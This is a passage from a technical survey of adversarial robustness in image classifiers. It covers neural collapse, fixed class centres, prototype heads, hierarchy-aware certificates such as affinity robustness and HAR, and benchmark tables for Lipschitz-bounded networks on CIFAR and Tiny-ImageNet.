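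Researchers often measure separation by the distance between class means in the representation. Suppose two classes have the same number of images, and each image of one is paired with an image of the other. The difference between the class means is the average of the paired differences in the representation, so its length is at most L times the average distance between the paired images. The means can therefore be far apart even if a few images of the two classes almost coincide, and these are the pairs that matter most.

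Making each class more compact doesn't relax the limit, and it can shrink certificates. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with class A between −2 and −1 and class B between 1 and 2. An encoder that leaves them unchanged has L = 1, and with the boundary at 0, the input −2 has a certified radius of 2. Another encoder replaces everything below −1 with −1 and everything above 1 with 1. It also has L = 1 and maps each class to a single point, but every input in either class now has a certified radius of 1. The boundary hasn't moved, so −2 is still safer than −1, but the certificates no longer show it.

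### Neural collapse

Ordinary training can produce compact, well-separated classes without a special loss. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, reviews a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. The pattern appears when training continues long after the network first classifies every training image correctly. The representations of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles, forming the corners of a regular simplex (the generalisation of an equilateral triangle to more classes). The last layer's weight rows line up with these means, and the network in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

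A regular simplex makes the smallest angle between classes as large as possible. For K vectors of length 1, the squared length of their sum equals K plus all the dot products between different vectors, and it can't be negative. The average of these dot products is therefore at least −1/(K − 1), and in a regular simplex every pair has exactly this value. For ten classes, the angle is 96° and the corners are 1.49 apart, only 5% farther than perpendicular vectors, which are 1.41 apart. For a thousand classes, the difference is 0.05%.

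Kothapalli's review lists adversarial robustness among the benefits of this geometry. Part of the support comes from Parseval networks, but these constrain the weight matrices of the hidden layers, which also limits L, so their robustness is weak evidence that the arrangement of the classes helps. The usual theoretical explanation of neural collapse doesn't show whether it helps either, because it treats the representations as free variables, as if the network could place every training image anywhere. Under that assumption, the simplex is optimal for representations of limited size, but the model doesn't limit how fast the representation changes with the input.

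In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG and a ResNet18 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested whether the collapsed arrangement survived when the images were perturbed. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly affected the collapse. Projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero, and the representations of the perturbed images no longer clustered by true class or formed a simplex.

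When Su and colleagues grouped the perturbed CIFAR-10 images by predicted class, a clear structure reappeared. The mean of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class, deviating by 11°, compared with 96° between classes. The attack therefore carries a representation from one corner of the simplex towards another, rather than just over the nearest boundary. Su and colleagues call this "cluster leaping".

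Another attack aimed to move every image of class 1 to class 2, every image of class 2 to class 3, and so on. It succeeded on every image, and the perturbed class means again had the angles of a simplex, though their lengths differed. The attack moves an image by at most 1.74 in ℓ2 distance but moves its representation across roughly the whole separation S, so L must be at least about S/1.74, and a larger S would only imply a larger L.

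Adversarial training also produces a simplex, but makes it stable under perturbation. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the representations of clean and perturbed training images formed simplices that coincided, although the perturbed images were more scattered around the corners. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean also gave a robust classifier. Clean images form a simplex after both ordinary and adversarial training, so finding one doesn't indicate whether the network is robust.

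A network can also be robust without collapsing. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalizes differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images. Su and colleagues trained robust networks with it, but the measures of collapse remained about ten times further from the ideal than after standard adversarial training. All of these results are for training images. On test images, even ordinary networks did not collapse fully, and adversarially trained networks collapsed less than ordinary ones.

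Su and colleagues also built nearest-mean classifiers from the early layers of ordinary networks. These classified about 40% of the adversarial images correctly, while the complete networks misclassified all of them. However, the attack targeted the complete network's output, so this result shows only that those perturbations transfer poorly to the early layers. An attack on the early-layer classifier might find perturbations that fool it.

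### Fixing the class centres in advance

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, built the simplex into the training objective. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, so a network can keep lowering it by moving representations outwards, which leaves them thinly spread. Pang and colleagues wanted dense clusters instead, because earlier work had found that robust training needs more data than ordinary training. They reasoned that a dense region would contain enough examples for the network to learn a robust rule there.

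Density in the representation is a questionable proxy for robustness because it depends on scale. Halving every d-dimensional representation vector multiplies the density by 2^d, but rescaling the head to match keeps every prediction, and therefore robustness, the same.

Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss is

½ · ‖φ(x) − μ_y‖²,

where μ_y is the centre for the correct class y. The centres are the corners of a regular simplex, fixed before training at a distance of 10 from the origin, and the classifier chooses the nearest one. For ten classes, the centres are 14.9 apart.

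Pang and colleagues reported the following results on CIFAR-10 under an attack that uses 50 steps of projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% |
| MMC with randomly placed centres | 92.3% | 18.4% |
| MMC with simplex centres | 92.7% | 24.8% |
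| Adversarial training with cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% |
| Adversarial training with MMC | 83.0% | 53.5% |

If these figures had held, MMC would have given a substantial gain with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Random centres provided most of that gain, so arranging the centres ideally mattered less than making the clusters compact.

The gain disappeared when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen published defences with methods designed for each one. In the MMC network, the score of the predicted class was near 0 and the others were near −200, close to the negative squared distance between centres (−222). Such large differences make the softmax cross-entropy hard for an attack to optimise. Dividing the scores by a constant changes no prediction, but doing so before attacking lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%.

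Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and used gradient descent to move the representation directly towards each wrong centre in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). The same idea works without fixed centres. Against a different CIFAR-10 defence, they searched for a perturbation that gave an image nearly the same features as a clean image of another class, and this attack always succeeded.

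Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation included no analysis of adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues did report attacks that used the MMC loss, including one that moved the representation towards a chosen wrong centre. That attack reduced accuracy to 26.6%. Its objective is the same as Tramèr and colleagues' apart from a constant factor, so the most visible difference is that Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes and needed only one to succeed.

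Pang and colleagues' measurements already suggested that the encoder had a large Lipschitz constant. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a prediction, needed an average of 0.17 on their network and 0.07 on the cross-entropy network. A representation that starts at its own centre must move at least 7.45, half the distance between centres, before another centre is nearer. If an input change of 0.17 moves it that far, the encoder stretches the perturbation about 44 times.

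The images don't require nearly so much stretching. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images lie at least 4.58 from any image of another class. An encoder could send each of these images to its class's centre with a Lipschitz constant of 14.9/4.58, or about 3.3. By Kirszbraun's theorem, this map extends to all other inputs with the same constant, so each of these images would have a certified radius of 2.29. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the map would classify new images well or that training would find it, but it shows that the centres can be 14.9 apart without making the network fragile.

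### Separating classes with longer codes

Verma and Swami proposed another kind of separation in 2019. They gave each class a codeword of M binary digits, trained a separate classifier to predict each digit, and chose the class whose codeword was nearest to the predicted digits. As with error-correcting codes that protect messages against noise, if any two codewords differ in at least 2t + 1 digits, the correct class remains the nearest when up to t digits are wrong.

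Longer codes increase the separation between codewords, but they also increase the Lipschitz bound. If two codewords differ in half of their M digits, they are √(M/2) apart. If each digit's classifier has a Lipschitz bound of ℓ, the list of M outputs can move up to √M · ℓ times as far as the input. The guaranteed radius is then √(M/2) / (2 · √M · ℓ), or about 0.35/ℓ, for any M. A longer code can increase the radius only if no single perturbation moves many outputs at once. Verma and Swami hoped to achieve this by training each classifier on a different grouping of the classes.

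They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the reported accuracy was still nearly 40% at a radius of 0.5. At that radius, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% on ten equally common classes. The attack failed because the code passed each output through a sigmoid and then took logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable.

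After removing these steps and switching to a hinge loss, Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy at 0.031 to under 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and counted the attack as successful if it worked at any step, which brought accuracy below 5%. They conclude only that the original evaluations failed to support the claims, not that the underlying techniques have no merit.

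### Nearest-prototype classifiers with a certificate

A prototype classifier that works directly on the input has no encoder to stretch distances, so the prototype head's radius of (d⁻ − d⁺)/2 applies to the input itself. Here d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the predicted class, and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class.

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann proposed this certificate for adversarial robustness in 2020. According to Khan and colleagues, computing it for an entire test set took roughly as long as randomised smoothing takes for one CIFAR-10 image.

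Under the ℓ2 norm, simple geometry gives a larger radius. The boundary between two prototypes w⁺ and w⁻ is the plane halfway between them, and the distance from x to it is

(d⁻² − d⁺²) / (2 · ‖w⁺ − w⁻‖) = ½ · (d⁻ − d⁺) · (d⁻ + d⁺) / ‖w⁺ − w⁻‖.

The last factor, (d⁻ + d⁺) / ‖w⁺ − w⁻‖, is at least 1 by the triangle inequality, so the simpler formula never overstates the radius. For example, if d⁺ = 1, d⁻ = 3 and the prototypes are 2.5 apart, the simpler formula gives a radius of 1, while the exact distance is 1.6. With several wrong prototypes, the smallest of these distances is a valid radius. Moving the prototypes further apart doesn't necessarily increase the radius, because it increases the denominator and also changes d⁺ and d⁻.

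Voráček and Hein developed tighter certificates for prototype classifiers in 2022. On MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, their method achieved a certified robust accuracy (CRA) about 6 percentage points higher than the method of Saralajew and colleagues. Khan and colleagues report that this was the best result among deterministic methods.

Pixel distance is a poor guide to the class of a colour photograph, so for CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein measured perturbations with LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from the activations of a trained network. They reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% CRA, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same comparison had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under attack. The certificate covers images that are close in LPIPS distance. It gives no ℓ2 radius without a bound on how fast LPIPS distance grows as pixels change, so the 40.5% isn't comparable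 with CRA at 36/255.

### Prototypes behind a constrained encoder

Khan and colleagues tested their combination of a learned encoder and a prototype head. They trained each encoder with cross-entropy, either alone or with their penalty for stretching random noise by more than a target factor. They then froze the encoder and compared three heads on the same representations. One was the linear layer from training, and another was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a wide gap between classes. The third had one prototype per class, each an image that the encoder mapped into the representation.

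The encoders were small, with two or three convolutional layers and 16 or 64 outputs. The table shows results without the penalty, then with it. The last column gives the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbations with which the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the prototype head's prediction.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, linear head | Clean accuracy, SVM head | Clean accuracy, prototype head | Perturbation needed, prototype head |
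|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% → 98.4% | 98.3% → 98.5% | 97.8% → 98.1% | 1.57 → 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.0% → 76.3% | 78.8% → 76.8% | 79.2% → 76.5% | 0.194 → 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 73.2% → 65.2% | 78.1% → 68.4% | 76.4% → 67.2% | 0.387 → 0.414 |

On MNIST, the penalty nearly doubled the perturbation needed for a successful attack, from 0.91 to 1.79 for the linear and SVM heads, without reducing accuracy. The other attacks used ℓ∞ perturbations. Under projected gradient descent at a radius of 0.20, the constrained encoder with the prototype head kept 52.9% accuracy, while the accuracy of every network without the penalty fell to nearly zero.

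The gains on colour images are much less certain. On CIFAR-10, the prototype head showed no improvement against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the same norm as Khan and colleagues' theorem. On Imagenette, the increase of 0.027 is smaller than the noise between runs. Repeating the experiment changed the result for the ordinary linear head from 0.36 to 0.46.

The ℓ∞ results are mixed too. On Imagenette, the SVM head did best under projected gradient descent, and the prototype head did best under a weaker one-step attack. Khan and colleagues report in their results section that the penalty clearly helped the linear and SVM heads resist small perturbations on colour images, but in their discussion they say that it helped these heads only on MNIST.

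Khan and colleagues stress that the penalty certifies nothing, and training didn't fully meet the target even on the sampled noise. Their target factor was 0.032, but 25% of the sampled MNIST pairs and 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs still exceeded it at the end of training. Making the penalty ten times as strong reduced violations, but it lowered accuracy much more on Imagenette than on MNIST. On Imagenette, violations fell from 55% to 13% of pairs and clean accuracy fell from 66% to 31%. On MNIST, violations fell from 25% to 4% and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

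Even with no violations, the Lipschitz constant could be far above the target, because random noise rarely points in the direction that the encoder stretches most. The average stretch on MNIST was 0.028. For a linear encoder with 784 inputs and 16 outputs, the average squared stretch of random noise is the sum of the squared singular values divided by 784. An average stretch of 0.028 therefore corresponds to a Lipschitz constant of about 0.2 (6 times the target) if the encoder stretches 16 directions equally, and about 0.8 (25 times the target) if it stretches only one.

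Khan and colleagues conclude that ordinary training never enlarges distances by a factor of more than 0.707, because the penalty was almost zero for targets at or above that value. Random noise can't establish this, since by the same calculation the linear encoder could have a constant of nearly 20.

The experiments don't show whether the penalty improved separation per unit of L, because Khan and colleagues report neither the distances between classes nor a bound on L. The larger perturbations on MNIST suggest it did there, at least for the images and attacks they tested.

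The prototype head's apparent robustness needs a stronger test. Even without the penalty, it was more robust than the linear and SVM heads under most attacks, and Khan and colleagues consider the choice of head more important than the penalty. But they attacked the linear and SVM heads using cross-entropy and the prototype head using its own training loss, which includes a sigmoid. If that sigmoid flattens the gradients, the attack could miss adversarial perturbations that exist.

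There is also a theoretical reason for caution. In a fully collapsed network whose class means are centred at zero and have equal length, the class with the largest linear score is also the class with the nearest mean, so the two heads should be equally robust. A real difference is still possible, because Khan and colleagues' networks may not have collapsed and their prototypes need not sit at the class means. A more convincing test would move the representation directly towards each wrong prototype, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the MMC centres.

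## Using a hierarchy of classes to decide which confusions to rule out

The certificates described so far protect a prediction against every other class equally, which many applications don't need. Mistaking a leopard for a jaguar is usually less serious than mistaking it for a lorry, and some images have more than one defensible label, such as a satellite photograph of a road crossing a river. A guarantee limited to the distinctions that matter is easier to prove, because a small score margin over a similar class no longer prevents certification.

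### Certifying a set of classes

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) certifies a set of classes instead of a single one. Let T_k(x) be the k classes with the highest scores at x. A classifier is top-k robust at x with radius ε if T_k stays the same for every input within ε of x. The order of the classes within the set may change.

For a fixed k above 1, top-k robustness isn't always easier to achieve than ordinary robustness. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network scores leopard 2.00, jaguar 0.50 and lorry 0.45. A small perturbation can't move leopard out of first place, but it could put lorry ahead of jaguar, so the network is top-1 robust but may not be top-2 robust. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-K robustness, which requires top-k robustness for at least one k from 1 to K. Ordinary robustness is the case K = 1, and it implies the relaxed property for every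 larger K.

As before, a perturbation of size ε lowers the lead of class j over class i by at most ε · L_ji, where L_ji is the Lipschitz bound for that pair. The set T_k(x) therefore can't change if

F_j(x) − F_i(x) > ε · L_ji for every class j inside the set and every class i outside it.

Every class in the set then still outscores every class outside it, so the same k classes have the highest scores. With a single ℓ2 bound L for all the scores, the condition is that the k-th highest score exceeds the next one by more than √2 · L · ε. Read literally, the published definition lets k vary from one perturbed input to another, but the certificate proves the stronger property that the same k classes score highest throughout the ball.

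For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the required gap is 0.20. Suppose the scores are 2.00 for leopard, 1.90 for jaguar and 0.30 for lorry.

| Set | Gap between the lowest score inside and the highest outside | Certified at 36/255? | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| {leopard} | 0.10 | No | 0.07 |
| {leopard, jaguar} | 1.60 | Yes | 1.13 |

A perturbation smaller than 1.13 might still change which cat ranks first, but it cannot bring the lorry into the set. The choice of K matters because a set containing every class is certified at any radius but gives the user no information.

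For training, Leino and Fredrikson adapt GloRo's extra "cannot certify" class so that it has the highest score only when every permitted set fails the test. Certification still takes one pass through the network, since all the gaps are calculated from the same scores.

### Specifying the acceptable confusions

Relaxed top-K robustness would accept {leopard, lorry} as well as {leopard, jaguar}. Affinity robustness lets the user rule out the first by listing affinity sets, which are groups of classes that may be confused with each other. A certified set must lie entirely within one of these groups. The groups may overlap, so they don't have to form a tree.

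Leino and Fredrikson used overlapping groups for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses between hard left, left, straight on, right and hard right. Only neighbouring instructions could share a group, so no perturbation within the certified radius could turn "left" into "right". Their network rejected 19.5% of inputs at a radius of 0.01 and certified a batch in milliseconds. An earlier formal method took an average of 7.6 hours per certified input, and 16% of inputs timed out after 12 hours. The comparison favours the newer method, because Leino and Fredrikson trained their network to have the property, while the earlier method searched for a separate radius for each input.

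Affinity robustness can also reject an input when no allowed perturbation can move the top prediction outside the affinity set. Suppose the scores are 2.00 for leopard, 1.85 for jaguar, 1.70 for lorry and 0.30 for tiger, and the three cats form an affinity set. With a required gap of 0.20, neither {leopard} nor {leopard, jaguar} passes, and every larger set contains the lorry. Yet leopard leads lorry by 0.30, so no perturbation within 36/255 can make lorry the top prediction.

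If only the top prediction matters, it is better to certify it directly, taking the usual pairwise radius over only the classes that would be harmful to confuse with it. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) specifies these classes with a cost matrix. A positive entry marks a harmful change from one class to another, and the certificate does not cover changes whose entry is zero. If the positive entries differ, the evaluation adds up the entries for all changes that the certificate can't rule out. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies a cost matrix to smoothed classifiers.

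### How much the relaxed guarantees gain

Leino and Fredrikson compared their networks with ordinary GloRo networks at a radius of 36/255. EuroSAT contains small satellite images in ten land-use classes, and CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. In the table, an image counts as correct if its certified set contains the true class, and as rejected if the network can't certify any permitted set.

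| Dataset | Guarantee | Certified and correct | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Ordinary | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway and river may join any class | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | The same, and two kinds of cropland may share a set | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
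| CIFAR-100 | Affinity: superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% |

These gains aren't in ordinary CRA, because a set of five classes counts as much as a single correct label. When several sets pass the test, the relaxed top-K score uses the largest. The relaxed network certified 55.3% of Tiny-ImageNet images, but only about half of the certified sets contained the true class, compared with about 98% on EuroSAT.

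EuroSAT suits the method because its labels overlap. The ordinary network rejected 39% of highway images, and the relaxed network certified 72% of the rejected ones. Many of the resulting label sets were sensible, pairing "highway" with "annual crop" for a road through fields or with "residential buildings" for a road near houses. Relaxed top-3 robustness gained 15.9 percentage points, of which the broader affinity guarantee gave 7.0. Some of those 7.0 points may come from the difference in training loss, because the EuroSAT affinity networks used cross-entropy and the ordinary network used a version of TRADES.

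The relaxed top-5 network also learned to group similar classes, although its training had not used the superclasses. On CIFAR-100, 78% of the sets it certified lay within one superclass, whereas two classes chosen at random share a superclass only 4% of the time. However, a set with one class always lies within a superclass, so the 78% overstates how well the network grouped similar classes. Leino and Fredrikson don't give the share of such sets.

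Rejection rates give better evidence that training with the groups helps. If the relaxed top-5 network also rejected the other 22% of its certified sets, its rejection rate would rise from 56% to about 66%. The network trained with superclass affinity had a rate of only 60%.

### Separate networks for coarse and fine decisions

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, build the hierarchy into the architecture. One network estimates the probability of each coarse class, such as animal or vehicle, and a separate network for each coarse class estimates the probabilities of its fine classes. Multiplying the two gives the final probability:

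P(leopard) = P(large carnivore) × P(leopard, given large carnivore).

Ma and colleagues train the component networks of their hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) network independently, using adversarial training or TRADES, so the improvements they report are empirical. The HAR network has no Lipschitz bound or robustness certificate.

Testing robustness to coarse mistakes requires an attack designed to cause them. Ordinary projected gradient descent searches for any wrong class, and on a standard CIFAR-10 network, 80% of the mistakes it caused stayed within the correct coarse class. Ma and colleagues therefore target each fine class outside the correct coarse class in turn and count the attack as successful if any attempt works. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, coarse accuracy was 87.4% under the ordinary attack and 72.0% under theirs.

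The next table compares a single network with HAR at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The 25-class dataset is a subset of CIFAR-100 with five coarse classes.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy on fine classes | Coarse accuracy under the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 84.3% → 79.8% | 72.0% → 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.7% → 77.8% | 79.8% → 81.2% |
| 25 classes | Adversarial | 62.0% → 57.5% | 42.2% → 52.3% |
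| 25 classes | TRADES | 59.3% → 55.4% | 48.0% → 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 58.6% → 48.5% | 24.0% → 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.1% → 46.6% | 28.8% → 28.9% |

On the two smaller datasets, HAR made coarse mistakes harder to cause. On CIFAR-100, the gains were four images and one image out of the 1,000 tested, while clean accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. HAR also had about four times as many parameters as the single network on CIFAR-100, because it needed 21 networks. On the 25-class dataset, HAR had about 29 million parameters compared with the single network's 26 million, although Ma and colleagues state that the single network was larger.

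Their targeted attack isn't always the strongest one. On CIFAR-100, it left a HAR network trained only on clean images with a coarse accuracy of 3.3%, but an attack on the coarse network alone reduced that accuracy to zero. The figures for the adversarially trained networks may also be too high.

Ma and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, a single network with a hierarchical loss. They summed the fine-class probabilities within each group to get coarse probabilities, then added a coarse cross-entropy term to the usual loss. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this raised clean coarse accuracy from the 91.6% of ordinary cross-entropy to 95.6%, but lowered coarse accuracy under the targeted attack from 77.4% to 22.3%.

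The ordinary attack did not reveal this weakness. The hierarchical network's accuracy on fine classes was 38% under that attack, but every coarse mistake is also a fine one, so the true figure can't exceed 22%. The network had probably learned to resist the attack used in training without becoming robust.

A classifier split into coarse and fine stages can still be certified. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network first chooses the coarse class, and the program then runs only the fine network for that class. If the coarse label has a certified radius of 0.5 and the fine network's decision has one of 0.1, the fine label is certified up to 0.1, the smaller of the two.

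### Weighting perturbations by class distance

A hierarchy can also determine which perturbations a classifier should withstand. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) measure a perturbation by how far it moves an image towards training images of other classes. If u is the direction from x to such an image and d is the distance, the perturbation δ has a threat of

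max(0, δ · u) / (½ · d)

in that direction, and its overall threat is the largest of these values. A threat of 1 means that the perturbation moves x halfway towards an image of another class.

Multiplying the denominator by a weight W between 0 and 1 takes the hierarchy into account. W is the distance between the two classes in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. Suppose a leopard image is 20 away from both a jaguar image and a lorry image, with a weight of 0.2 for the jaguar and 0.9 for the lorry. A threat limit of 1 would let an adversary move the leopard image 10 towards either one without the weights, but only 2 towards the jaguar and 9 towards the lorry with them. The classifier therefore has to withstand much larger changes towards distant classes than towards similar ones.

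Muthukumar and colleagues attacked six published ImageNet classifiers and found nearly the same robust accuracy with and without the weights. They took this as a sign that the models can't distinguish distant classes. The weights only remove perturbations from the permitted set, so they can't lower true robust accuracy. But three of the six models scored one percentage point lower with them, so the attack was too imprecise to support a conclusion from such small differences. It used a standard ℓ∞ method and only afterwards moved the perturbations into the permitted set.

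Lipschitz certificates don't fit this measure well. The permitted set includes large changes, such as heavy blur, that don't point towards another class, and these changes lie far outside the ℓ2 balls that current networks can certify.

### Coarser labels for uncertain pixels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so an image may need hundreds of thousands of certificates. SegCertify, an earlier method based on randomised smoothing, abstains at every pixel where no class gets a large enough share of the noisy predictions. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) assigns a coarser label instead. If 55% of the predictions for a pixel are "car" and 40% are "truck", neither reaches a threshold of 75%, but "vehicle" does.

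Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network on a few noisy copies of the image and average the class probabilities at each pixel.
2. Choose a level of the hierarchy for each pixel. The closer the top two classes are, the coarser the level.
3. Run the network on fresh noisy copies and convert each prediction to the chosen level.
4. Certify the label if a statistical test shows that its probability exceeds the threshold, and abstain otherwise.

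Using the same copies to choose the level and to test it would invalidate the statistical guarantee.

A method could certify every pixel by labelling everything "object", so Anani and colleagues score labels by how specific they are. With C fine classes, a correct certified label that covers G of them scores 1 − log G / log C. On Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with 19 classes, a fine label scores 1, a group of four scores 0.53 and a label covering all 19 scores 0. *Hier-COS* (2025) identifies a similar problem with a common measure of ordinary mistakes, which averages the tree distance between the true and predicted classes over misclassified images only. A classifier can therefore improve its score by making additional mild mistakes.

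The results below are for an ℓ2 radius of 0.22 and 200 images from each dataset, with SegCertify first and the hierarchical method second.

| Dataset | Average information score | Pixels without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.81 → 0.83 | 14% → 10% |
| ACDC (driving in bad weather) | 0.57 → 0.59 | 27% → 22% |
| PASCAL-Context | 0.46 → 0.48 | 31% → 26% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K (171 classes) | 0.52 → 0.54 | 28% → 18% |

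The hierarchy mainly reduces abstentions. The information score rises by only 0.02, even though Anani and colleagues chose the thresholds for each dataset to maximise it.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) replaces sampling with a Lipschitz bound. Combining a Lipschitz-bounded network with affinity sets would make the hierarchical method deterministic. With no sampling error to control, the program could test every level of the hierarchy on the same scores and keep the most specific label that passes.

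### Does coarse separation leave less room for fine distinctions?

A fixed Lipschitz bound limits how far a given change in the input can move the scores. If a network uses some of that movement to separate cats from lorries, it might not be available for separating leopards from jaguars.

For a 1-Lipschitz network to certify an image of a leopard and an image of a jaguar at radius ε, its scores must differ between the two images by at least 2ε in the direction that distinguishes the two cats, which is 0.28 for ε = 36/255. The direction that distinguishes cats from lorries is perpendicular to this one, so if the images are a distance D apart, the scores can differ by at most √(D² − 0.28²) in that direction, by Pythagoras. This limit is about 0.10 for D = 0.30 and 0.96 for D = 1. The two distinctions therefore conflict seriously only when the images are barely far enough apart to certify at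 all.

Even then, the bound doesn't always force a trade-off. It limits how much the output can change as the input changes. A linear network has to divide that change between fine and coarse distinctions in the same way everywhere, but a nonlinear network can use it for fine distinctions between the two cats and for coarse ones between the cats and the lorries. Using a separate signed-distance score for each class gives every distinction its full radius at once. Most CIFAR-10 images are much more than 0.28 away from any image of another class.

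A trade-off is more likely to come from limited capacity and a poorly chosen loss. By Lai and colleagues' capacity argument, widening the margins of coarse distinctions, which are often easier, can leave less capacity for fine ones. Using a separate offset for each pair of classes could limit this waste. For example, the loss could set a target radius of 1 against lorry and 36/255 against jaguar, and push only weakly once an image meets both targets.

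No published experiment appears to measure this trade-off. Measuring it would require training one architecture with a fixed Lipschitz bound, varying the weight on coarse distinctions and reporting CRA at both levels. Leino and Fredrikson don't report the ordinary CRA of their relaxed networks. Ma and colleagues report accuracy under attack at both levels, but their results are mixed. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, HAR gained 7.5 percentage points on coarse classes and lost 3.8 on fine ones, while on the 25-class dataset it gained 10.1 on coarse classes and 1.7 on fine ones. These networks also differ in size and have no Lipschitz bound.

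No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a Lipschitz-bounded network with a hierarchical loss, either. The closest recent method, from *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses adversarial training. In that paper, models trained to resist attacks on fine classes did poorly when the attack targeted superclasses. The method fine-tunes CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on perturbations that raise the loss at several levels of the hierarchy at once.

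Dong and colleagues place the classes in hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge, and point out that this allows margins of unlimited size. But the same geometry magnifies small changes in the encoder's output near the edge, so a larger hyperbolic margin doesn't by itself imply a larger radius in the input space.

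## What certified robustness costs in accuracy, and what size and data recover

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained an ordinary convolutional network that classified 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The most accurate Lipschitz-bounded network trained on the same images reaches 85%, with a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of 73% at a radius of 36/255. Larger networks and extra training images have narrowed both gaps, and several theorems address how much of the remaining accuracy loss is unavoidable.

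### Results on the standard datasets

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier networks, all without generated training images.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
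| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 136M | 43.7% | 33.7% | 26.3% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 236M | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 83M | 53.0% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
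| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 1.1B | 32.1% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 83M | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

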